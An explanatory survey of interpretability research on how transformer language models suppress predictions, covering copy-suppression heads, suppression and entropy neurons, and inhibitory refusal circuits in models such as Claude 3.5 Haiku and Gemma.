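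The researchers then measured how much each head favoured the false word over the true one. Several heads in layers 7 to 10 strongly supported copying. Two heads, 10.7 (33%) and 11.10 (37%), accounted for 70% of all the opposition. Both attended to "Google", as the copying heads did, but lowered its logit by about 1.1. They did nothing in particular to raise the logit of "Apple". This is what copy suppression predicts. The two heads would presumably treat a true statement the same way, since they respond to a word that is both predicted and present in the text, whether or not it is correct.

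Ablating the two heads reduced the share of factual answers from 4.13% to 0.65%, while multiplying their attention to the false word by five raised it to 50%. The researchers applied the multiplication after the softmax, so the attention weights no longer had to sum to one and the heads could write more strongly than they could in the unmodified model. The multiplication therefore shows how large an effect these heads can have, but the ablation is a better guide to their normal effect. In Pythia-6.9B, the same change to three heads raised the share of factual answers from 30% to 50%.

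Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025) repeated the study in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*. All 10,000 prompts for GPT-2 small were supposed to have the true answer as the model's top prediction before the false statement was added, but they found that only 5,179 did. The main result held after they filtered out the rest, and strengthening the two heads raised the share of factual answers from 5% to 46%.

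Rephrasing the second sentence as a question had about the same effect without any change to the heads. "What company developed iPhone?" doesn't repeat the wording of the false statement, which makes the model less likely to copy from it, and GPT-2 small then chose the true answer about half the time. Strengthening the heads as well almost eliminated the false answer. But on more than 1,300 of the 4,329 prompts, the model now predicted neither company, because when one word's score is lowered, the model predicts whichever word ranks next, and that isn't always the true answer.

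The effect also depended on the prompt's topic. Over half of the original prompts were about cars or computers, and many of the product names included the maker's name, as in "Honda Aviator". With the two heads strengthened, the true answer scored higher than the false word in these categories and in one on the internet and telecoms. In all the others, the false word still usually scored higher. Dotsinski and colleagues conclude that the most important heads vary with the topic. Alternatively, the same heads may act in every category, but the true answer may get less support from the rest of the model in some of them.

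### Larger and newer models

Copy suppression also occurs in other models, but GPT-2 small has the clearest example found so far. McDougall and colleagues applied the QK test to every head in GPT-2 Medium, and the two that stood out most were among the three most negative heads on the name task. They also found weaker copy suppression in Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. Pythia uses separate matrices for embedding and unembedding, so the behaviour doesn't depend on a shared matrix.

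The suppressing heads that Dahiya and Blondin identified in three Pythia models perform at least part of the same sequence. Their average attention weights on the second mention of the repeated name are 0.93, 0.34 and 0.53, from the smallest model to the largest. To count as full copy suppression, they would also have to attend to the name because earlier layers predict it.

In the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama-2, McDougall and colleagues found heads that suppress copying on ordinary text, but each had a much smaller direct effect. On the name task, the heads no longer divided clearly into those that support the right name and those that oppose it. The researchers suggest that models with more heads spread the work among them. Similarly, in Llama 3.1 8B, Dotsinski and colleagues found no small group of heads that opposed the false word. Strengthening the two heads that most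 favoured the true word raised the share of factual answers only from 15% to 22%. They caution that the logit lens may simply be less reliable in this model.

If suppression is spread across many heads, it may be easier to see in whole layers than in single heads. In *Promote, Suppress, Iterate*, Yan and Jia (2025) asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct for lists, such as three cities in a given country. The evidence suggested that the models avoided repetition by promoting every suitable city at each step and then suppressing those already named, rather than by inhibition, in which some heads would steer others away from cities already on the list. At each step, the MLP blocks raised the scores of all three cities that the model would eventually list, including any it had already given. From about layer 28 of 32, attention lowered the scores of the earlier answers.

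To check where this came from, Yan and Jia isolated what attention layers wrote when they attended to particular words. Attention to an earlier answer lowered that answer's score, as in copy suppression. In the middle layers, attention copied the country's name to the final position, which helped the model recall cities. In the late layers, attention lowered the score of the country's name, which would have been a wrong answer. The late MLP blocks also lowered the scores of earlier answers, but by less when the researchers blocked attention to those answers. The study covers only lists that the models got right, and uses one prompt template for each model and type of list.

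Work from 2026 finds that attention in late layers also lowers words' scores in other settings, though its contribution is usually minor. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studies instructions not to use a certain word, which put that word into the context. In the last few layers, attention lowered the forbidden word's logit. On prompts that strongly invited the word, attention in layer 27 contributed −1.2 to the logit when the model obeyed and −0.8 when it failed. The MLP block in the same layer raised the logit, contributing +9.7 when the model obeyed and +12.4 when it failed. The MLP's contribution therefore differed between the two outcomes by almost seven times as much as attention's.

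Results on negation are similar. A model that reads "not" has to move away from the answer it would otherwise give. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) found that attention in the middle layers of Llama-3.1-8B suppresses the original answer only weakly, and that the model more often builds up the negative answer directly. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) identified five heads in Gemma 3 12B that contribute to the change. When their outputs were restored to what they would have been without the negation, 21.4% of the shift between the two answers was reversed, compared with 2.1% for random sets of heads. One of them, head 31.13, resembles a copy suppressor. Restoring only what it read from the answer's tokens in the prompt made the original answer about 14% more likely and the alternative about 3% less likely.

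## Which neurons lower the scores of words or remove earlier signals?

An attention head has to attend to a word in the context before it can lower that word's score. A neuron in an MLP block has one fixed output vector, so its weights already determine which tokens it can affect. Let w_out be the neuron's output vector, a its activation on the current text, and u_t the direction of token t in the unembedding. Leaving aside the final normalisation, the neuron changes the logit of token t by

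a (u_t · w_out)

Multiplying the unembedding matrix by w_out gives one number for each token in the vocabulary. When the activation is positive, the neuron raises the scores of tokens with positive numbers and lowers the scores of those with negative numbers. In GPT-2, where activations are rarely far below zero, these numbers are a good guide to the neuron's effect when it fires.

### Suppression neurons

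*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) sorts neurons by the shape of this list and finds three common patterns.

| Kind of neuron | Effect on the vocabulary | Example | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Raises a related set of tokens, leaves most others alone | Years from 1700 to 2050 | High kurtosis, positive skew |
| Suppression | Lowers a related set of tokens, leaves most others alone | Tokens containing an open parenthesis | High kurtosis, negative skew |
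| Partition | Raises one part of the vocabulary and lowers the rest | Raises tokens that begin with a space, lowers those that don't | High variance |

Kurtosis measures how much of a distribution lies in its tails. It is 3 for a normal distribution and much higher when a neuron strongly affects a few tokens and barely affects the others. The sign of the skew shows whether the neuron raises or lowers the scores of those few tokens.

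To find neurons that appear every time a model is trained, the researchers compared five copies of GPT-2 Medium that differed only in their random seed. For each neuron in one copy, they found the neuron in each other copy whose activations correlated with it best over 100 million tokens. They averaged these correlations, subtracted what random mixtures of neurons achieved, and counted the neuron as universal if the result was above 0.5. By this measure, 1.23% of neurons in GPT-2 Medium and 4.16% in GPT-2 small were universal. These percentages include neurons of every kind, such as those that respond to a single word, but in the later layers almost all universal neurons were prediction, suppression or partition neurons.

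Gurnee and colleagues then applied the statistics to every neuron, universal or not. Prediction neurons become increasingly common from about the middle of the network, but at the very end the balance shifts suddenly to suppression neurons. This pattern appeared in all five copies and mostly held in five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

Surprisingly, suppression neurons fire far more often when the next token belongs to the set they lower. A neuron that lowers the scores of years, for example, tends to be active just before a year. The researchers suggest that such neurons fire when a year is plausible but not certain, and that several neurons raising or lowering the same set together produce a better estimate than any one of them could. This is a conjecture based on when the neurons fire, but if it is right, these neurons respond, like copy suppression, to a prediction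 that is already forming. Unlike copy suppression, they act on a whole class of tokens, whether or not any of them appears in the text. They may also partly explain why late MLP layers often lower the score of the top token.

### Entropy neurons

One neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 Medium had the fifteenth largest weights in the model, yet its effect on the logits varied less from token to token than that of any other neuron. This puzzled Gurnee and colleagues because training penalises large weights, so a neuron with no effect should have shrunk.

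The neuron acts through LayerNorm, which divides the residual stream by its standard deviation just before the unembedding. If a neuron writes a long vector in a direction that barely affects the logits directly, the vector still increases the standard deviation. LayerNorm then shrinks everything else in the stream, and all the logits move closer together. This flattens the probabilities and so raises their entropy, which is why Gurnee and colleagues called this an entropy neuron. When they fixed its activation at higher values, entropy rose on average while the rank of the true next token hardly changed. In some cases entropy fell instead, so they suspected that the full mechanism was more complicated.

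In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) used singular value decomposition to check whether such unread directions exist in GPT-2 small. They measured how strongly the unembedding reads each of 768 perpendicular directions. The singular values drop sharply to nearly zero for roughly the last dozen, and the entropy neurons write almost exclusively to those directions.

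They then ablated one neuron at a time by setting its activation to its average, and measured the change in loss. The total effect is the change when LayerNorm recomputes its divisor after the ablation, and the direct effect is the change when the divisor is held at its original value. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, the two effects hardly differed. For six entropy neurons, the total effect was much larger, and in some cases the direct effect was only a small fraction of it. In Llama-2 7B, ablating the corresponding neurons changed the entropy of the output but rarely changed which token ranked first. Stolfo and colleagues also found entropy neurons in GPT-2, Pythia, Phi-2 and Gemma 2B.

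This is damping, which differs from suppressing a token. Take the earlier example, in which "love", "war" and "peace" have logits of 3, 2 and 0. If an entropy neuron doubles LayerNorm's divisor, the logits become 1.5, 1 and 0. The probability of "love" falls from 71% to 55%, while "war" rises from 26% to 33% and "peace" from 4% to 12%. "Love" stays first no matter how strong the damping is, whereas subtracting 2 from the logit of "love" alone put "war" first. An entropy neuron reduces the lead of whichever word is ahead, and its output vector is unrelated to "love". Direct logit attribution misses this effect because it treats the divisor as fixed.

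Stolfo and colleagues also describe token frequency neurons, which raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of the token's frequency, rather than affecting only a related set of tokens. This moves the prediction towards or away from the overall token frequencies, which are a reasonable guess when the model has little other information.

### Clearing out the current word

GPT-2 embeds and unembeds tokens with the same matrix, so any part of the residual stream that still pointed along the current token's direction would raise that token's score as the next token. Clearing the direction early would prevent this.

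Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, found neurons in the OPT models (125 million to 66 billion parameters) that seem to remove earlier signals. Many neurons in these models fire on particular tokens or short sequences of tokens. Their outputs promote likely next tokens and also remove information about the token that made them fire. Larger models have more of these token detectors. They also have more neurons that never fired on a large and varied collection of text, including over 70% of the neurons in some layers of the largest model.

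The residual stream can almost stop pointing to the current token within one layer. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) trained a model with the architecture of GPT-2 small and found that a measure of this alignment fell from 0.45 at the start to 0.003 one layer later. The model still has the information, because the first two layers move it to directions that don't correspond to any token.

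Attention heads can also erase earlier signals, as in the four-layer model that Dao and colleagues studied. If an ablation removes the signal that a component normally erases, the component erases less. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* reports this effect in late neurons and calls it anti-erasure.

A neuron's weights can suggest that it erases earlier signals. If its output vector points opposite to its input vector, the neuron fires when a direction is present and then subtracts that direction. Gurnee and colleagues found this arrangement, which they described as a mystery, in nearly all of the most frequently active neurons in the GPT-2 models and Pythia-160M. Most of these neurons were in the first quarter of the network.

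### Gated neurons can reverse their output

Most recent models use gated neurons, which compare the residual stream with two vectors instead of one. If x is the normalised stream, the activation is

a = Swish(w_gate · x) × (w_in · x)

where Swish(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z)). Swish is close to z when z is large and positive, and close to zero when z is large and negative. The second factor can be any number. Suppose that the gate's input is 2, so Swish returns 1.76, and that the second factor is −3. The activation is then −5.28, and the neuron writes the opposite of its output vector. If that vector raises years, the neuron now lowers them.

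In models with gated neurons, the skew of a neuron's effects can't distinguish prediction neurons from suppression neurons. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, point out that reversing both w_in and w_out leaves a gated neuron's behaviour unchanged. But reversing w_out turns positive skew into negative skew, so the same neuron could be classified as either type. The results from GPT-2 and Pythia don't have this problem, because their neurons are not gated.

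Oskin found that 48% of the components contributing most to a prediction in Llama-3.2-1B had negative activations, compared with 47% in Qwen2.5-1.5B and none in GPT-2 small. Oskin then amplified individual components and checked whether the tokens identified from their output vectors rose. For components with negative activations, the tokens rose only 4% of the time in the Llama model and 11% in the Qwen model. When Oskin accounted for the sign of the activation, the predictions about the tokens were right for 96% of all components in the Llama model and 97% in the Qwen model.

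### Enrichment and depletion in twelve models

Gerstner and Schütze avoid the ambiguity by comparing what a neuron reads with what it writes. Their main measure is the cosine similarity

cos(w_in, w_out) = (w_in · w_out) / (|w_in| |w_out|)

which stays the same if both vectors are reversed. A neuron with a value near 1 is an enrichment neuron, because it adds more of the direction it detects. With a value near −1 it is a depletion neuron, which reduces that direction. The gate makes a further distinction. If w_gate lies along the same line as the other two vectors, the neuron responds to a single direction. If w_gate is perpendicular to them, enrichment or depletion is conditional on something else. For example, a conditional depletion neuron might reduce a prediction of "review" only when the text calls for a verb.

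The researchers applied this to 12 models from the Gemma, Llama, OLMo, Mistral, Qwen and Yi families. In every model, the median cosine was positive in the early and middle layers and negative at the end, but few late neurons come close to exact opposition. They counted a cosine as clearly positive only above 0.5 and clearly negative only below -0.5. In Llama-3.2-3B, about 25% of neurons wrote along a direction they also read, and over 80% of these were conditional enrichment neurons. Depletion neurons were relatively few and mostly in the last few layers. Some other models had many conditional depletion neurons in their middle-to-late layers.

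This is nearly the reverse of the older pattern. In GPT-2, neurons with opposed input and output vectors are mostly early, and some of the OPT neurons that remove the current token are early too. Gerstner and Schütze take the contrast as a sign that gated models have quite a different internal structure. The models also differ in training data and size, so it isn't certain that gating is the cause.

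Depleting a direction can raise a token's score instead of lowering it. One conditional depletion neuron in OLMo-7B fires when the residual stream points away from "these" but towards words such as "nowadays". It weakens the component pointing away from "these", which makes "these" more likely, as in "these days".

Such neurons can be hard to label because one neuron can both suppress and promote the same word. Another neuron in OLMo-7B has an output vector that points away from "again". It often fires strongly on punctuation just before "meanwhile" or "instead", where it probably helps rule out "again" as a similar but wrong word. When "again" is a plausible continuation, however, the gate's input can be slightly negative. Swish is also slightly negative for such inputs, so the activation changes sign and the neuron makes "again" more likely. Gerstner and Schütze think depletion in the last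 layers removes attributes that the next prediction does not need, but they had not yet tested this with ablations.

### Do MLP layers mostly promote or suppress?

Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, argued that MLP layers work mainly by raising the scores of candidate words. They used 2,000 examples to study a 24-layer GPT-2 and a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia. In each layer, they took the ten neurons that wrote the largest vectors and measured how much each one changed a particular word's score. They did this both for cases where an MLP layer moved the model's final answer into first place, where it stayed, and for cases where an MLP layer caused the biggest fall in rank of a word that had been first.

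| GPT-2, ten largest neurons per layer | Highest score | Mean score | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The final answer moves into first place | 8.5 | 1.3 | −4.9 |
| The leading word falls | 4.0 | 0.1 | −3.6 |

Even when the leading word lost its place, these neurons did not lower its score on average. Other words seem to have overtaken it because their scores rose more. In the Wikipedia model, the mean scores were close to zero for both kinds of event.

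The lowest scores show that some neurons strongly suppress words, which the average hides. The scores are also raw, not measured against the average token, so some of what counts as promotion may make a word less likely. Finally, the cases where an answer took first place came only from layers before the last one, while suppression neurons are most common at the very end of the model. Gurnee and colleagues therefore amended the claim to say that late MLP layers both promote and suppress.

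A figure from Oskin's paper appears to go much further. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) cites it as finding that, across 18 models, the total contribution against the predicted token is a median of seven times the contribution "carrying it", and the abstract of Oskin's paper uses nearly the same words. This sounds as if opposition outweighed support by seven to one, which would be strange, since the predicted token is the one that got the highest score.

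The ratio is opposition divided by the net contribution, which is support minus opposition. If some components add a total of 8 to a token's logit and others subtract a total of 7, the net contribution is 1 and the ratio is 7, even though opposition is only seven-eighths of support. In Oskin's own GPT-2-sized model, the median ratio is 20, so opposition is about 95% of support.

The size of these totals also depends on how finely one divides the model. Oskin counts each neuron separately and splits each attention head's output into channels (64 per head in GPT-2 small). If two channels of one head contribute +3 and −2, the opposition is 2, but counting the head as a whole gives a contribution of +1 and no opposition.

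Oskin tested whether the opposition targets particular words, using pairs of positions where the last four tokens were the same but earlier text led the model to confidently predict different words. Oskin could then examine, at each position, the word the model predicted at the other. If the model had ruled that word out by suppressing it, the word should face more opposition than other candidates. The table gives total opposition as a fraction of total support.

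| Model | Word that lost | Another of the top 50 candidates | Random token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oskin's GPT-2-sized model | 0.96 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| GPT-2 small | 0.86 | 0.88 | 1.01 |
| Gemma-3 1B | 0.86 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.91 | 0.92 | 1.00 |

The losing word lost because the winner's logit received a larger net contribution, by a median of three to five logits, and not because components specifically suppressed the loser. The net contribution to the losing word's logit was positive in at least 95% of pairs. Removing the eight components that most lowered this logit raised it about as much as the same procedure raised another candidate's. The suppression was also spread over as many components as it would be if the signs of all the contributions were random.

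Part of this cancellation doesn't depend on the text. When Oskin separated each component's average activation from its variation, the average accounted for about three quarters of both support and opposition in the GPT-2-sized model, half in GPT-2 small and a quarter in the Gemma and Qwen models. Oskin attributes most of the cancelling contributions to maintaining the residual stream. In the GPT-2-sized model, one fixed linear transformation of the incoming stream, the same for every text, accounts for 74% of what a typical layer adds. This makes the explanation plausible, but it doesn't show that the contributions that fit the transformation are the same ones that cancel at the output.

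Geva and colleagues measured something different from Oskin. They averaged the effects of the largest MLP contributions, layer by layer. Oskin added up all positive and all negative contributions to the final logit, from both attention and MLP blocks. A model can have a lot of cancellation and still select its answer mainly by promotion, and Oskin's comparison of winning and losing words supports that view.

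Oskin looked for groups of components that lower the score of one particular word and found none. That result does not rule out the more specialised mechanisms found in GPT-2. A neuron that lowers the scores of all years would affect the losing year and its closest rivals alike, so comparing them would not reveal it. Head 10.7 acts on words that are both predicted and already in the text, and Oskin's pairs were not limited to such cases. Removing eight components would also leave most of that head's 64 channels in place.

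## How does one feature switch another off?

Features in a learned dictionary can also inhibit one another. A transcoder feature reads the residual stream along one direction and writes to it along another. If what it writes points against the direction that a later feature reads, it lowers the later feature's activation. The best-documented example is in Claude 3.5 Haiku. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found features that lead this model to decline a question, and other features that switch the first group off when the question is about something familiar.

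### What counts as inhibition

Two features that are never active together may have no effect on each other. To show that one inhibits the other, researchers need three things:

- a negative weight, or a path with a negative overall effect, from the first feature to the second;
- evidence that the second feature would otherwise be active;
- an intervention that removes the first feature and brings the second one back.

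Suppose that a target feature has a bias of +2 and receives −3 times the activation s of a source feature. If the target's activation cannot fall below zero, it is

max(0, 2 − 3s)

The target is on by default, with an activation of 2 when the source is absent (s = 0). When the source is present (s = 1), it lowers the sum to −1, which switches the target off. The +2 could be a constant, or it could come from other features that are active throughout a conversation.

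The table compares this target with two others. One responds to a cue u that happens to be 1 when the source is absent and 0 when it is present. The other has the same negative weight as this target but a bias of −1.

| Target's activation | Source absent | Source present | Source present, then set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inhibited: max(0, 2 − 3s) | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Only anticorrelated: max(0, 2u) | 2 | 0 | 0 |
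| Off anyway: max(0, −1 − 3s) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Setting the source to zero distinguishes the first two targets, which observation can't do. Researchers often set a feature to a large negative multiple of its normal activation instead. With s = −20, the inhibited target rises to 62, far above its normal maximum of 2, but the target that was off anyway also rises, to 59. Such an intervention confirms that the weight is negative, but not that the target is on by default.

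### Michael Jordan and Michael Batkin

Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku which sport Michael Jordan plays, and asked the same about Michael Batkin, a name they had made up. Haiku answered "Basketball" for Jordan, but replied with an apology for Batkin, saying it could find no definitive record of such a person. When they gave it "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" as plain text, outside the chat format, it continued with "Pickleball". Guessing is a reasonable way to predict text, and later training teaches the model not to guess when acting as an assistant.

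The attribution graph for the apology contains a group of "can't answer" features. They get direct positive input from features that fire on almost any human-assistant conversation, so they seem to be on by default. The pieces of Batkin's name and a general feature for first names activate "unknown name" features, which add to the input of the "can't answer" features. Sports features push the model to name a sport, but the route to an apology has the stronger effect.

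Jordan's name activates features specific to him, which activate "known answer" and "known entity" features. Both sets inhibit the "can't answer" features, and the model answers "basketball". Because these graphs leave out inactive features, a fully inhibited feature would not appear in the graph for Jordan, so the comparison with Batkin was essential. From the Batkin prompt to the Jordan prompt, the "known answer" group rose from 28% to 100% of its maximum. The "unknown name" and "can't answer" groups both started at 100%, and one fell to 4% and the other to 10%.

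The researchers then changed one group at a time. The strengths in the table are multiples of normal activation.

| Prompt | Intervention | Most likely outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Batkin | None | Start of a refusal 99.7% |
| Batkin | "Known answer" at +5× | Chess 51%, tennis 14%, hockey 9%, start of a refusal 9% |
| Batkin | "Can't answer" at −10× | Chess 39%, tennis 11.5%, hockey 7% |
| Batkin | "Unknown name" at −20× | Chess 88% |
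| Jordan | None | Basketball 99.9% |
| Jordan | "Can't answer" at +20× | Start of a refusal 54%, basketball 34% |
| Jordan | "Known answer" at −20× | Openings that lead to replies such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified" 91% |
| Jordan | "Unknown name" at +20× | Basketball 99% |

Each way of turning off the refusal made Haiku invent a sport for Batkin. The "known answer" features turn off the refusal but contain no information about chess, so the model guesses.

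The circuit clearly meets the first two criteria. The graph has negative connections from the "known answer" group to the "can't answer" group, and the Batkin prompt shows that the "can't answer" features are active when nothing familiar appears. The evidence of release is weaker. When "known answer" was set to −20× in the Jordan prompt, the two inhibited groups rose to 30% and 300% of their usual maximum. The 300% figure suggests that the intervention artificially raised one group's activation as well as removing the inhibition, as in the example with s = −20.

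Lindsey and colleagues' method holds features fixed up to a chosen layer, which guarantees that direct effects within those layers match the graph. They therefore put most weight on changes in the model's output. These changes mostly agreed with the proposed circuit, but boosting "unknown name" in the Jordan prompt did not produce a refusal at any strength that left the model working. Because of this result and the high strengths needed elsewhere, they concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

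### Recognising a name without knowing the fact

The circuit may also explain why a model sometimes invents answers about real people. Haiku declined to name a paper by Josh Batson, who co-wrote the study, and its "known answer" features were inactive. When the researchers activated those features at +5×, Haiku described Batson as a researcher who had written several papers but still declined to name one. At +15×, it called him an American author and named a non-existent work on business ethics, "The Batson Principle".

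Haiku made a similar mistake without any intervention when asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. It named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he did not write. Several "known answer" and "known entity" features were weakly active and inhibited the features for refusing. When the researchers set these "known" features to −10×, the "unknown name" and "can't answer" groups rose to 80% and 57%, and Haiku declined to name a paper without more context, though it still said that Karpathy had written many influential ones.

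Here the inhibition seems to depend on whether the name is familiar, when it should depend on whether the model can recall the particular fact. Once the refusal is switched off, the model gives a plausible answer. Lindsey and colleagues claim this only for some hallucinations, and the Karpathy case comes from a single prompt.

Training experiments point to the same difficulty. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) distinguishes hallucinations that draw on what a model knows about the subject from those that don't. After a LLaMA model was trained to refuse on 1,000 examples of the second kind, it refused 82% of new questions of that kind, but only 28% of questions where its wrong answer drew on knowledge of the subject. Even when it was trained on questions where it did draw on such knowledge, it refused only 33% of new ones. The paper attributes this to the model's internal states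 on these questions, which vary too much from subject to subject for it to learn a general rule.

### Known and unknown entities in Gemma and Llama

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found independent evidence for features that track familiarity a few months before the study of Haiku. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, they tested Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters on basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if the model got every fact wrong, and they discarded the rest.

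They then searched sparse autoencoders for latents (entries in the learned dictionary) that were active on the last token of one group's names but not the other's. For unknown entities, a latent's score was

share of unknown names on which it is active − share of known names on which it is active

For unknown entities, the researchers chose the latent whose lowest score across the four categories was highest, which ruled out latents that responded only to one category, such as unknown films. They found the known-entity latent in the same way, with the two shares swapped. The latents that best separated known from unknown entities were in the middle layers. One was active on "LeBron James" and another on the invented name "Wilson Brown".

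To test whether these latents affect refusals, Ferrando and colleagues put 100 questions about unknown entities to the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, which already refused some of them. Adding the unknown-entity latent's direction to the residual stream raised refusals to almost 100% in every category, while adding the known-entity direction lowered them slightly. Altering the weights so that no component could write along the unknown-entity direction greatly reduced refusals. In individual examples, adding the unknown-entity direction made the model refuse a question about a famous player, and adding the known-entity direction made it invent an answer about Wilson Brown. Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B showed similar but weaker effects.

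The autoencoders came from the base model, which had not yet been trained to refuse. Chat training therefore seems to have connected refusals to an existing signal for familiarity.

This study found inhibition of attention in Gemma 2 2B. Heads 18.5 and 20.3 attend to an entity's name and copy facts about it to the final position, and they attend more to known entities than to unknown ones. Adding the unknown-entity direction at a known name reduced their attention, and adding the known-entity direction increased it. An unfamiliar name may therefore both promote a refusal and make it harder for the model to retrieve an answer. However, the researchers added these directions at about twice the length of the residual stream vector, so normal activations may have much smaller effects. The study did not test whether the known-entity latent inhibits the unknown-entity latent, the kind of link Lindsey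 and colleagues proposed.

### Attempts to reproduce the circuit

In a joint review, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from five organisations, including Anthropic and Google DeepMind, report that other groups have reproduced many of the findings on Haiku in small open models. But the review's examples concern reasoning, grammar, spelling and numbers rather than refusals.

*Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, attempted the comparison between Jordan and Batkin. It used the base model, which has no default refusal to inhibit. Adding 4,697 features from the Jordan prompt to the Batkin prompt at twice their normal strength raised "basketball" from 3.4% to 12.5% and made it the top answer. At five times normal strength, "basketball" fell to 1.6%. This effect differs from the one in Haiku, where activating general "known answer" features led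 the model to guess chess. The features added to Gemma included ones specific to Jordan, so they probably supplied "basketball" themselves.

Ablating features gave no support for a specific circuit. Ablating all 4,697 features in the Jordan prompt cut the probability of "basketball" from 72.8% to 42.3%, but ablating the same number of random features had roughly the same effect. Ablating the 106 features that were shared by three known people and absent for the invented people lowered the probability by only 1.8 percentage points.

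Results from the chat version of the same model pose a more serious challenge. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026), a simple classifier perfectly separated real from invented entities using the model's activations from layer 5 onwards. One latent in layer 22 was active on 88% of the invented names and none of the real ones, but multiplying its activation by up to 50 did not change how often the model refused. The direction along which a hand-picked measure detected unfamiliarity was also nearly perpendicular to the direction that promoted refusal (cosine 0.12).

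A latent can detect unfamiliar names without causing refusals. This does not necessarily contradict Ferrando and colleagues, who used latents from the middle layers. Heads 18.5 and 20.3 have already read the entity's name by layer 22 of 26, so a latent there may come too late to affect what they retrieve. The two studies also used different kinds of intervention and different latents.

### Is refusal the default in other models?

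Models differ greatly in how often they decline to answer. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports refusal rates of 62.9% for a Llama model and 1.7% for a Qwen model on PopQA, a set of factual questions. We can't tell from the refusal rate whether the Qwen model has no default refusal or has one that almost any question switches off.

In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined the internals of ten chat models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, using questions that had no definite answer or lacked the information needed to answer them. For each question, they compared the highest logit among tokens that begin a reply such as "I don't know" with the highest among all other tokens. On average, the models favoured answering on 27% of these questions.

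Nguyen and colleagues then found the attention heads and MLP blocks that most affected this comparison. Those that promoted answering were in earlier layers, while those that promoted abstaining were in later layers and were often too weak to reverse the preference. This looks like the opposite of Haiku's circuit, where refusing is the default and recognition overrides it. But they measured whole heads and MLP blocks, so they could have missed individual features that are on by default. They also classified components by how their contributions differed between answerable and unanswerable questions, rather than by whether those contributions were positive or negative. The results are good reason not to assume that Haiku's arrangement is universal, but they do not test the inhibitory links that Lindsey and colleagues described.

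### A default "no" in Gemma 3

The clearest evidence of release comes from an experiment on Gemma 3 27B. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) added a vector for a concept such as "bread" to the residual stream and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. The model answered no when no vector was added, but reported a thought in about 39% of trials with one.

The researchers traced the default answer to "gate" features that promote "No". The most important gate, in layer 45, is most active when no vector is added, and its activation falls as the added vector gets stronger in either the positive or negative direction. Earlier features, called evidence carriers, become more active when the vector is present and write against the direction that the gate reads.

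To test this link, the researchers left the added vector in place but reset the carriers to the activations they had without it. The gate's activation roughly doubled, from 1,700–2,300 to 3,800–5,950 across six concepts. Resetting features with little estimated influence on the gate hardly changed its activation. This control is important because the researchers had selected the carriers partly for their effect on the gate.

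Changing the gates' activations changed the answer in both directions. When the vector was present, raising the top gates to the activations they have without it cut detection from 39.5% to 10.1%. When there was no vector, lowering them to the activations they have with it made the model report a thought in up to 25.1% of trials. Both interventions used activations that the features had reached in other runs, so they avoid the problem with setting a feature to −20 times its normal value.

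This circuit meets all three criteria, though the inhibition comes from an estimated hundreds of thousands of carrier features. Resetting the top-ranked carriers had only a modest effect on the model's answers. The gate's characteristic response was much weaker in the base model, so this default, like Haiku's refusal, seems to develop mainly during later training.

### Other inhibitory links in Haiku

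Lindsey and colleagues found another inhibited group of features when they asked Haiku for an advertisement about cleaning with bleach and ammonia, which produce a toxic gas when mixed. Haiku refused. In the graph, features for the assistant role and for refusal inhibited features for warning the user. When the researchers turned down the features for the conversation format, the reply began with a safety warning instead. This would be expected if the warning features had been released from inhibition, but the intervention also weakened the refusal, so the warning may have appeared partly because the refusal competed with it less.

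Inhibition can also raise a word's score indirectly, by suppressing features that lower it. When Haiku has to give the opposite of "small" in English, features for an English quotation mark inhibit features that both promote the equivalent word in other languages and lower the score of "large" in English. The quotation-mark features' direct effect on the features that promote "large" is weak and mixed. Replacing the English features with Chinese ones changed the answer to the Chinese word for "big", which confirms that these features help to choose the language. But the experiment added the Chinese features as well as turning down the English ones, so it did not isolate the inhibitory path.

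A negative weight may also have little effect on a particular prompt. To complete "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", Haiku has to use 9 as an intermediate result without giving it as the answer. One feature seems to represent this, and it lowers the score of "9" more than that of any other token. But its effect in the graph was weak. The largest negative contributions to "9" came from error nodes, which represent the part of the model's activity that the feature dictionary doesn't capture.

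## Do models repair damage by letting go of suppression?

When researchers ablate a component that supports an answer, the answer's logit often falls by less than the component had been adding to it. Later components change what they write and make up part of the loss within the same forward pass. Researchers call this self-repair. For an attention head, *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* defines it as

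self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head adds 0.5 to the right token's logit, and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Models never undergo ablation in ordinary use, so it is puzzling that they cope with it at all. One possible explanation is that a component that subtracts in proportion to an earlier head's output will subtract less once that head is gone, which offsets part of the loss. Alternatively, a component that was contributing nothing may start doing what the head did.

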